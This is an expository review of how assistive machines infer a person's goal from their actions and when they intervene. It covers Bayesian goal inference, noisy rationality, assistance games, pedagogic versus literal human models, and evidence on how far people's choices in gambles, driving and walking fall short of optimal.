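# Can a person's actions be assumed optimal when a machine infers their goal and intervenes?

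## How a machine infers a goal from actions and decides to help

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. A machine needs it when it is supposed to help a person who has not fully stated their goal. Examples include a robot arm that someone with a motor impairment controls by joystick, a file browser that offers shortcuts to folders, and a program that helps with a building someone else has started. Asking the person often doesn't solve the problem. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out that many goals lie on a continuum, such as how large to cut a bite of food, and cite earlier work in which requiring explicit communication made the collaboration worse.

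The machine watches a person's actions, forms a belief about their goal, and then decides whether to intervene. Both the inference and the decision need an assumption about how well people choose, and the simplest is that they choose optimally. An optimal person's goal would be easy to infer, but that person would never need correcting. Real people sometimes choose badly, which makes their goals harder to infer but is also the only reason a correction could help them.

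### States, rewards and action values

Most of this research describes a task as a sequence of states and actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the arm and of the objects on the table. An action is something the person or the machine can do in that state, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function scores states or actions by how well they serve what the person wants; a goal such as picking up the cup is a simple case. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Gori, Nioche and colleagues call it an agent's "rulebook" in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (2026).

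The action value, or Q-value, is the total reward expected from taking an action now and then following a stated policy, usually the best one. Immediate reward alone is a poor guide to action, because an action with no immediate penalty may lead to a bad outcome later.

Take a person who steers a robot arm by joystick. A cup stands on the left and a pill bottle on the right. The person wants one of them, and the machine does not know which. At each moment the person can push left, straight ahead or right. If the reward function charges one point per unit of detour and nothing for direct travel, the action values might look like this:

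| Goal | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Pill bottle | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Before the person touches the joystick, the machine gives each goal a probability of 0.5.

### From a push to a belief, and from a belief to a movement

When the person pushes the joystick, the machine revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new P(goal) ∝ P(action | state, goal) × old P(goal)

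The machine then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The more likely someone with a given goal would have been to act this way, the more probability that goal gains. The middle factor is the human model, the machine's assumption about how a person with a given goal chooses actions, and everything the machine learns from the joystick depends on it. Gori and colleagues use a very simple model for a cursor on a line, in which the user moves towards the target with probability 1 − ε and away from it with probability ε. For a robot arm, *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing the direction of the person's input with the motion the robot would make for each candidate goal.

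Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the goals on the list. If the list has only a cup and a bottle but the person wants a napkin, the cup and the bottle still share all the probability. To address this, Fu and colleagues use a language model to propose new goals as the scene changes, and they return full control to the person when the joystick inputs fit none of the goals. In their study with 12 participants, the method reduced the time people spent steering.

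Given a belief, what should the machine do? One answer is to wait until a single goal is clearly ahead and then help with that one. Javdani and colleagues call this predict-then-act, and they found that it can mean waiting a long time. In a task where people steered a fork towards bites of food on a plate, such a method assisted for only 31% of the time on average, and it took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold at all. Their alternative, which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had applied to software assistants, scores every possible movement under every goal and weights the scores by probability:

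expected value of a movement = sum over goals of P(goal) × Q(movement, goal)

At the start of the joystick example, this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1 for left. Right also comes to −1, and straight is −1 whatever the goal, so no movement is better than another. Now suppose the two objects were far away and close together, so that going straight had a value of −0.5 under either goal. Straight would then have the highest expected value, and the machine could help by driving the arm forward without knowing the person's goal. Turning would become the better choice only once one goal's probability passed 0.75. In Javdani and colleagues' experiments, users reached their goals faster and with less joystick input under a method of this kind than under predict-then-act. They also preferred it in the feeding task, though a simpler grasping task showed no statistical difference in preference.

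The weighted rule assumes that uncertainty about the goal will vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to a question or a movement that would reveal the goal. It also depends heavily on the belief being accurate. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares it with a cruder method that draws one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and helps with that. The weighted rule was safer when the efficient plan for one goal would have put another out of reach, because it kept both reachable. But in a problem where the inferences about the goal were inaccurate, the weighted rule failed, while the random method sometimes gave the right help.

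### Watching a person and acting alongside one

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior", so optimality is part of the problem statement. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define it more loosely as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour, without specifying how good the behaviour is. Even when the behaviour is optimal, many reward functions make the same policy optimal, so Ng and Russell had to add rules of thumb for choosing among them.

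In this classical setting, the machine only watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with building a helper this way. The first is that a robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of serving the person's reward. The harder problem is that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot watches does a poor job of teaching it to make coffee.

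Two lines of work brought the machine into the task. Fern and colleagues defined hidden-goal Markov decision processes. A person picks a goal from a finite list, the assistant sees the situation and the person's actions but not the goal, and the two take turns, with doing nothing usually among the assistant's options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined a more general model under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game. It consists of:

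- a set of states S;
- a set of actions for the person, A_H, and one for the machine, A_R;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on them;
- a starting distribution P₀ over states and reward parameters, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

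The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both players act and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected discounted total reward. In the joystick example, Θ has two members, the cup and the bottle, each with probability 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let both players act at once. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the person move first and the robot see that move before responding, which is closer to how a joystick works.

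The two models treat the person differently. Fern and colleagues treat the person's policy as a fixed part of the environment that "need not be optimal in any sense". In an assistance game, the person is a player who knows that the machine is watching and may act accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who can make two office supplies (two staples, two paperclips or one of each), after which a robot that has watched makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if acting alone. The robot would infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 now but gets the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. An action chosen partly to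 show the machine what the person wants is called a pedagogic action, and a machine that assumes the person is optimising alone will misinterpret it.

Assistance games assume that the person knows the reward function. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption and studies people who are still learning what they like. Methods that assume optimal or nearly optimal choices can fail in this case.

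The models are also hard to solve exactly. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method, even when the world behaves predictably. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. These algorithms approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best achievable joint result, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Approximate methods work much better than those worst cases suggest. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft that can handle more than 10^400 possible target buildings.

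### Adding help, suggesting and overriding

An intervention is anything the machine does that changes what would have happened if the person had acted alone. For the question of optimality, what happens to the person's own action matters most.

Sometimes the machine helps by taking its own actions and leaves the person's actions unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant digs out the foundation once a player has outlined a house, or finishes the roof while the player works elsewhere. With a simulated player, it cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158, while the finished share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%. Fern and colleagues tested a simpler case, a grid of rooms where the assistant tries to open the door a person is about to need. It saved 12 graduate students just over half of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved a quarter, and an assistant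 that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Opening the wrong door had no penalty for these people, so the assistant never had a reason to leave the doors closed.

A suggestion, such as the folder shortcuts in Fern and colleagues' third experiment, changes the outcome only if the person acts on it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that can only give advice, and gives it a model of how a person with unknown rewards and biases will behave after hearing that advice. The machine therefore has to predict the person's response as well as infer their goal.

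An override replaces the person's action or order with another. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a chess assistant may substitute its own move for the player's a limited number of times. Robot arms offer a sliding scale, because every joystick command passes through software before anything moves. Many systems blend the two commands:

executed command = w × machine's command + (1 − w) × person's command

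At w = 0 the person steers alone, and at w = 1 the machine has full control. Javdani and colleagues warn that blending the two commands can fail badly even when either alone would have succeeded. For example, if the person steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, the average of the two runs into it. The person may also not know which goal the machine has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), on assistive arms for people with motor impairments, describes users who keep steering because they cannot see that the robot has correctly inferred the goal, and users who notice a wrong inference only when the arm has gone well off course.

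### Where the assumption of optimality enters

The machine first uses its model of the person in Bayes' rule, when it infers a goal from an action. Fern and colleagues left the person's policy open in their definition, but their working assistant started from the assumption that people are close to rational. It used a form of noisy rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones remain possible. For a restricted model they made a stronger assumption, that the person is competent and always accepts help that suits the goal. Each refusal then lets the machine rule out every goal the help would have suited, and with two equally likely goals it can guess wrong at most once. This guarantee depends on the assumption, because if a person who wanted the cup refused a leftward movement by mistake, the machine would rule out the cup, and no later evidence could restore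 it.

The assumption of optimality also matters when the machine judges whether an action needs correcting. To decide whether a push is a mistake, the machine compares the push's action value with that of the best alternative, and action values usually assume the best possible actions afterwards, which a fallible person may not take. The chess assistant in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* therefore looks for the move with the best expected result given how this particular player will continue, including their errors. That move can differ from the best one under perfect play. Fern and colleagues also simulated the person's later actions when they scored possible help. The version of their assistant that kept updating its model of the user saved slightly more actions than one with a fixed default model (55% against 51%), though the difference is within the margin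 of error.

The people who would gain most from correction are likely to fit a model of optimal action worst. In the user study of *Assistron* (2026), a robot arm that takes joystick and voice commands, participants who did worse with the joystick alone improved their completion times more with assistance (correlation 0.76). Both measures include the unassisted time, which accounts for some of the correlation, but its direction is what one would expect.

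If a machine assumes that a person's actions are optimal both when it infers their goal and when it decides whether to intervene, it will never find anything to correct. Suppose the person may want either a bottle or a cup, and pushes right, toward the bottle. The machine infers that they want the bottle, which makes the push correct. For the same reason, it never has a reason to disobey an order. It can treat the push as a mistake only if it keeps the cup as a possible goal, which requires a human model in which someone who wants the cup sometimes pushes right.

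## What it means to assume that an action is optimal

How much probability a human model gives to mistakes, and to which ones, depends on what its designers mean when they assume that people act optimally. Researchers use the idea in at least four senses:

- Strict optimality: the person always takes an action with the highest action value for their goal.
- Noisy rationality: the person usually takes a good action, and the worse an action is, the less often they take it.
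- Optimality given the person's own beliefs and mental limits: the person does the best they can with what they know and what they can work out.
- Optimality as communication: the person takes the action with the best result once the machine's reaction to it counts too.

Whether an action is optimal can depend on whether it is judged by the person's beliefs or by the action values. If someone wants the cup and wrongly believes that it is on the right, pushing right is the best choice given that belief, even though it has the lowest action value.

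### From strict optimality to noisy rationality

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes strict optimality. Two of its three algorithms start from a complete optimal policy, and the third, for more realistic cases, starts from a finite set of observed paths. In the joystick example, strict optimality means that someone who wants the cup pushes left with probability 1. A single push to the left therefore raises the probability the machine assigns to the cup from 0.5 to 1. But if the person's hand slips once, so that they push left, left and then right, neither goal could have produced the sequence. Both likelihoods are 0, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by 0, and the machine can't assign a probability to either goal.

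Noisy rationality avoids the problem by giving every action some probability:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × Q(action, goal)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and in the limit of infinite β they choose only the best. At β = 1, someone who wants the cup pushes left with probability 0.67, straight ahead with 0.24 and right with 0.09. Someone who wants the bottle pushes left with probability 0.09. After one push to the left, the machine's belief that the person wants the cup is therefore 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09), or 0.88. At β = 0.25, someone who wants the cup still pushes right a quarter of the time, so the same push raises the belief only to 0.62.

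| Observed pushes | Strict optimality | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Left, left, right | undefined | 0.88 | 0.62 |

These figures assume that the action values stay the same from one push to the next. Each push to the left then multiplies the odds that the cup is the goal by exp(2β), and each push to the right divides them by the same amount, so a slip cancels one good push and the machine can continue its inference. The value of β depends on the units of the reward. If the designer counted two points per unit of detour instead of one, β = 0.5 would describe the same behaviour that β = 1 describes here.

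Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula to infer reward functions by Bayes' rule, with β representing the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. They showed that Ng and Russell's older approach is a special case, because when the policy is optimal and fully known, its algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior. They also tested both methods on simulated agents that fell a little short of optimal, one because it had not finished learning and another because it planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards substantially better in both cases.

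A year later, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a similar formula from a different starting point. Suppose a driver's trips average a certain number of motorway miles and left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce those averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than the averages require. In a predictable world, the probability of a whole path is then proportional to exp(total reward of the path), and the size of the rewards has the same effect as β.

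Applying the exponential to whole paths rather than to single actions can change the predictions. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The path version gives each road a probability of one third. In the action version, the driver first chooses between two equally good turns, so the separate road gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two versions on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The routes predicted by the path version shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.3% for the action version. A method that looks for rewards that make the observed routes clearly better than all others reached 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. The differences were statistically significant, but allowing for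 noise improved the match by only a few percentage points for these professional drivers, who knew the city.

Psychologists adopted the same formula as a theory of how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of dots moving through mazes and asked which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. They compared the answers with several models that use the formula but differ in what a goal can be. A model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only with a low β, which fits most paths moderately well but none closely. The model that best matched people's answers allowed the goal to change along the way. Under that model, moving the joystick left, left, right could also mean that the person wanted the cup and then changed their mind. The experiment is evidence about how people interpret movement,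 but it doesn't show whether people's own choices follow the formula.

### Why noisy rationality became the standard

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls a descendant of Ziebart and colleagues' method the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. Part of the appeal is convenience. Ramachandran and Amir justified their exponential by saying that it satisfied their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". It also adds only one number to the model.

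Noisy rationality also avoids a problem with strict optimality. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so under strict optimality it is consistent with anything a person does. Under noisy rationality, a person with no preferences would push left, straight and right equally often. If someone pushes left ten times in a row, the zero reward function gives that sequence a probability of (1/3)^10, while wanting the cup at β = 1 gives it a probability about a thousand times higher, so the pushes favour wanting the cup over having no preferences.

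The main alternative to a model built on rewards is one trained to imitate recorded human behaviour, which needs many recordings from the setting in question and may not carry over to a new one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that a model built on rewards needs much less data and transfers more easily, because it can predict what a person with a given goal would do in a room that nobody has recorded. They give this as a reason why noisy rationality is still widely used despite its faults.

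There is a more principled defence as well, which treats the noise as the result of limited effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises an argument that economists of thought might recognise: a person starts out indifferent between the actions and has to spend effort to find out which is best. Suppose they choose probabilities for the actions so as to maximise

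expected action value − (1/β) × distance from choosing at random

where the distance is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The best probabilities are exactly those of the noisy-rationality formula. In the joystick example at β = 1, always pushing left would avoid any detour but cost 1.10 points of effort. Choosing at random would take no effort and lose 1 point on average. The noisy mixture loses 0.42 points to detours and 0.27 to effort, 0.69 in total, which beats both. On this account β measures how much a person can afford to think, and a noisily rational person is making the best of a limited budget.

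*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews these justifications and still argues for alternatives, because people's limits take forms that one parameter cannot describe. The effort argument assumes that effort depends only on how far a choice is from random, so a decision made at a glance counts as taking as much effort as one that takes an hour of calculation if the resulting probabilities are the same.

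### What noisy rationality still assumes

Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but it implies that they are independent of one another and that serious ones are rare.

A machine treats a person's actions as independent when it multiplies the probabilities of successive actions together. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption and derive it from the assumption that the person follows a fixed policy, one that does not change with experience. The derivation works only if the reward function also determines which policy that is. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter who could take route A, B or C to the office. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A for four days. The commuter's policy is fixed, yet a machine that has the correct goal, reaching the office quickly, and assumes noisy rationality will still predict route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because earlier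 mistakes have no bearing on later ones in its model. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential to whole policies, so that each observed choice is also evidence about which policy the person follows.

When the goal is unknown, the same assumption makes the machine overconfident. Say someone wants the cup but pushes right three times because they have mixed up the two sides. At β = 1, the first push lowers the machine's probability that they want the cup to 0.12, and the third lowers it to 0.0025. But all three pushes come from the same mix-up, so together they carry little more information than the first.

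The assumption that worse mistakes are rarer comes from the exponential. At β = 1, an action that scores 2 points below the best action is about 14% as likely, and one that scores 10 points below it is about 22,000 times less likely. If a push to the right would knock the cup off the table, it might score 10 points below the best action for someone who wants the cup. After seeing that push, the machine would lower the probability that the person wants the cup to about 0.00005, so it would not treat the push as a mistake to correct. The machine thus comes closest to ruling out the mistakes most worth preventing, which is awkward if it is supposed to help. Lowering β to 0.25 keeps the probability at about 0.10, but ordinary pushes then become much weaker evidence of the person's goal.

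The assumption is reasonable enough for a person who sees what is at stake. People do take more care near the edge of a table, for example. It fails when the person doesn't know that the action would cause a large loss, because the size of the loss then doesn't affect how likely they are to act.

### Optimal given what the person knows

Baker and colleagues start from what philosophers call the principle of rationality, that people tend to choose efficient means to their ends, given their beliefs about the world. The models in their experiments simplify this by assuming that the moving dot can see the whole maze, so its beliefs always match its surroundings. The paper only sketches the fuller version, in which beliefs depend on what someone has been able to see. A lot of later work made the same simplification. According to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), most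 models of goal inference account for mistakes only as noise in the choice of action. The paper contrasts this with 18-month-old infants, who seem to allow for other people's mistaken actions well enough to offer help.

Restoring the clause changes the joystick calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person has the cup and the bottle the wrong way round, and that they always push towards where they think their goal is. Someone who wants the cup then pushes right with probability 0.2, and someone who wants the bottle does so with probability 0.8. After one push to the right, the probability that the person wants the cup is 0.2. It is still 0.2 after three, because someone who wants the cup but has the sides mixed up would push right every time. Under noisy rationality, the same three pushes reduced it to 0.0025.

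The machine can now find something to correct, but each push has more possible explanations. A confident push to the right may come from someone who wants the bottle and sees the table correctly, or from someone who wants the cup and misperceives the table, and no number of further pushes will show which. The machine needs other evidence, such as where the person was looking, or a prior estimate of how common such errors are. Limits on planning cause the same problem, since an action may be the best that someone could find in the time they had.

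### When the best action is the clearest one

The assumptions so far treat the person as acting alone, but in an assistance game the best action may be one that teaches the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their coffee example that an expert who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long. A person who wants the robot to make coffee tomorrow would do better to demonstrate both today, although neither helps with today's cup.

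They tested the idea with a simulated person who steered a robot across a grid. The robot then had to act alone on what it had learned. The expert demonstration went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned the location of that square and little else. A demonstration designed to teach also passed through other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the teaching demonstrations led to better inferences and better performance. The robot interpreted both kinds of demonstration as if the person were noisily rational and acting alone.

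They also varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be, and the teaching demonstrations worked best at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects near-perfect behaviour, the person can't show which of the many reward functions with the same optimal path is theirs.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish between literal and pedagogic people and robots. A literal person pursues the goal, with some noise, and a literal robot assumes that people do so. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people do that. In their example, a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show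 that it is allowed. If a literal robot that thought both rules equally likely sees someone on the pavement, it raises its belief that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A pedagogic robot becomes certain, because it assumes that anyone who was free to use the grass would have done so.

### The inference ceiling

The two-thirds figure is an example of a general limit that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call an inference ceiling. In their block-building task, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes, a wide shape or an L. After two moves, one block stands on top of another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block, and the robot places the last one.

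Consider a person who wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. How much can a literal robot learn from this? Someone who wants the wide shape has only one good move, so even a perfectly rational person makes it with probability 1. Someone who wants the L could place either block first and, with no reason to prefer one order, starts at the side half the time. If b is the robot's prior belief in the wide shape, Bayes' rule gives

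new belief = b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

A prior of 0.25 therefore rises to at most 0.4, because the move is also optimal for the other goal. A higher β does not raise this limit, since the formula already assumes perfect rationality, and a noisier person would leave the belief lower. If the true goal has k optimal moves, and these are among m optimal moves for the other goal, the limit is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When the two goals have the same optimal moves, the robot learns nothing about the person's goal by watching them.

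When the robot's belief in the wide shape is 0.4, it still assigns the L a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes an L. If the person instead places a block on top, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes an L. A person who wants the wide shape cannot get it with any move when its prior probability is below one third. In a longer task, a second equally informative move would raise the belief from 0.4 to 0.57, but this game ends after the robot's move.

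A pedagogic reading removes the ceiling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac imagine a person who anticipates how a literal robot will respond, and who knows that such a robot is itself only noisily rational. A correctly placed block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. With a prior of 0.25 and a robot whose own β is 1, the robot's most likely reply to a block at the side is a block on top, but 40% of the time it adds a second block at the side, which would spoil an L. A block on top tells the robot plainly that the person wants the L, and it then replies wrongly only 12% of the time. The person's two moves now have these expected values:

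| Goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

The two moves are no longer equally good for someone who wants the L. Starting on top is better because it is clearer to the robot, so the side move now signals the wide shape. A robot that expects people to reason this way raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.25 to 0.86 if it assumes the person has a β of 5, to 0.99 at a β of 10, and towards 1 as β grows.

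Signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward in this task, because someone who wants the L needs a block on top anyway. In the earlier example with paperclips and staples, the person gave up some reward to be understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when signalling doesn't reduce reward and every goal has its own signal, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint policy. The derivation also depends on the imagined robot making mistakes. If it never did, then for priors below one third someone who wants the L would get it after either move and would have no reason to favour the clearer one. As the imagined robot approaches perfection, the advantage of the clear move shrinks exponentially, and only an extremely rational person would still act on it. The paper demonstrates the method only through calculations on the block task, so we don't yet know whether people would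 pick up the convention.

A robot can also get around the ceiling without the person having to signal anything. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers the joint task towards situations in which different goals call for different next moves. Pancakes and muffins both begin with batter, so watching someone mix it doesn't reveal which they are making, but the next step may. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this robot inferred goals earlier and more accurately than robots using other methods. The approach depends on the robot being able to reach a revealing situation before it has to commit itself.

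### The risk of reading too much into an action

If the person is not trying to communicate, a pedagogic robot will see signals that aren't there. Milli and Dragan argue that this error is worse than the reverse one, and they prove it for any task in which person and robot share the same payoff. The proof ranks the four pairings. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is that person's best partner. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person, because teaching is meant to improve on acting literally. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is that person's best partner. A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

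They then tried both robots on recorded behaviour from 60 people, who had moved through a grid in which tiles of each colour were either safe or lost the player points. Some played only for themselves, while the others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. In theory, the pedagogic robot should have done better than the literal robot with this second group, but it did slightly worse even there, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were trying to teach. In simulations, that much inconsistency reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's, which explains only part of the shortfall.

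A more realistic model of the person did not fix the pedagogic robot's poor performance. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's actions better and yet infer their goals worse. A model predicts well if it gets the frequency of each action right, but inferring goals depends on how those frequencies differ from one goal to another.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the accuracy of the human model is not the only thing that matters. Whether or not the person means to teach, they argue, a pedagogic robot responds more to what the person does. This gives the person more control over the outcome and reduces the overconfidence that literal robots are known for. Their own block task is a good place to compare the two positions. Suppose that a quarter of people want the wide shape, that the robot knows this, and that everyone is otherwise perfectly rational. The share of games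 that end with the right shape would be:

| Person | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 75% | 62.5% |
| Pedagogic | 75% | 100% |

The results fall in the order that Milli and Dragan's proof requires, and the literal robot does better with literal people. But the 75% who succeed with it all wanted an L. The other quarter fail every time, however they play, whereas with the pedagogic robot everyone can get the shape they want once they know how it interprets their moves. The claim about control therefore holds, but the claim about overconfidence does not hold in this case. When a literal person who wants the L happens to start at the side, the pedagogic robot becomes almost certain of the wrong shape, while the literal robot gives that shape a probability of 0.4 and builds the right one. With these numbers, the pedagogic robot does better overall if more than a third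 of the people who want an L deliberately start on top.

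## How far people's choices depart from optimal

How much error a model of human behavior should allow for is an empirical question. Researchers have measured how far people fall short of optimal choices in gambling, driving, walking, chess and robot control, each time against a standard such as the highest average payout or the fastest route. A person can fall short by making a mistake or by wanting something the standard leaves out, so the choice of standard matters as much as the size of the shortfall.

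### Choices between gambles

For gambles, the usual standard is expected value, by which a 50% chance of $10 is worth $5. The choices13k dataset contains 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, so the dataset shows the share of answers for each gamble.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared people's choices with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. They used 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities. The correlation between the rule's predictions and the share of people choosing each option was 0.48; it would have been 1 if everyone had followed the rule. The average squared gap between the rule's prediction (0% or 100%) and the actual share was 0.258. Predicting an even split for every problem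 would have forecast the group's choices more accurately, because no share is more than 0.5 away from one half and the average squared gap therefore could not have exceeded 0.25.

This comparison is a harsh test of strict optimality, which predicts all-or-nothing choices. A noisily rational group would also split its choices, especially between gambles of nearly equal value, and its correlation with the rule would also be below 1. The correlation of 0.48 therefore doesn't show whether people err at random or favour particular kinds of gamble.

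Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, describes the kinds they favour. People's attitude to risk depends on whether they face a gain or a loss and on how likely it is, which gives a fourfold pattern:

| | Small probability | Moderate or large probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gamble: a 5% chance of $100 rather than a certain $5 | Play safe: a certain $95 rather than a 95% chance of $100 |
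| Loss | Play safe: a certain loss of $5 rather than a 5% chance of losing $100 | Gamble: a 95% chance of losing $100 rather than a certain loss of $95 |

One problem with assuming that people choose optimally is that the same outcome can count as a gain or a loss depending on how it is described. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) recounts a pair of questions that Kahneman and Tversky used to show this. Participants first imagined receiving $1,000 and chose between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a certain $500. Most took the certain $500. They then imagined receiving $2,000 and chose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. This time, most took the gamble. Both options in each question have the same expected value, so neither choice is a mistake when judged by expected value.

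Yet both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. A noisily rational person who cares only about the final amount would choose the certain option equally often in both, whatever their β, so noise can't explain why most people choose the certain option in one question and the gamble in the other.

Much of the apparent noise in risky choice seems to follow a pattern like this. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a four-parameter prospect-theory model to people's choices between gambles, and the model's predictions correlated with those choices at more than 0.75. choices13k used different gambles, so its figure of 0.48 is not directly comparable.

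### Routes through a city

People may not think hard about artificial gambling problems, but commuters repeat the same journey almost every day and lose time if they choose badly. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, put GPS recorders in commuters' cars around Minneapolis and St Paul for up to 13 weeks and identified 25,157 trips by 143 drivers. They counted a route as optimal if it was the fastest at that time of day, according to the average speeds the same cars had recorded on each road.

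Drivers followed the fastest route exactly on only 34% of all trips and 13.5% of commutes, which are longer and usually offer more alternatives. Allowing a 10% difference between the routes raised the shares to about 40% and 21.7%. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* reports similar results for another set of drivers, with 28% matching exactly and 38% within 10%.

But the drivers lost little time. About half of the trips in Minneapolis and St Paul took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer, though five minutes is a fifth of the average commute in the area. For a human model based on action values, the size of these delays matters more than the share of perfect choices. Noisy rationality predicts frequent small losses and rare large ones, which roughly matches the drivers' times.

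Pedestrians' choices are harder to explain as random error. In *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco with the shortest possible routes. People's routes were consistently longer, and the relative gap grew with the distance to the destination, mostly over the first kilometre. People also took different routes from A to B than from B to A. Random misjudgements of street length could add up to longer routes, but they would produce the same preferences among routes in both directions, because a street is equally long from either end.

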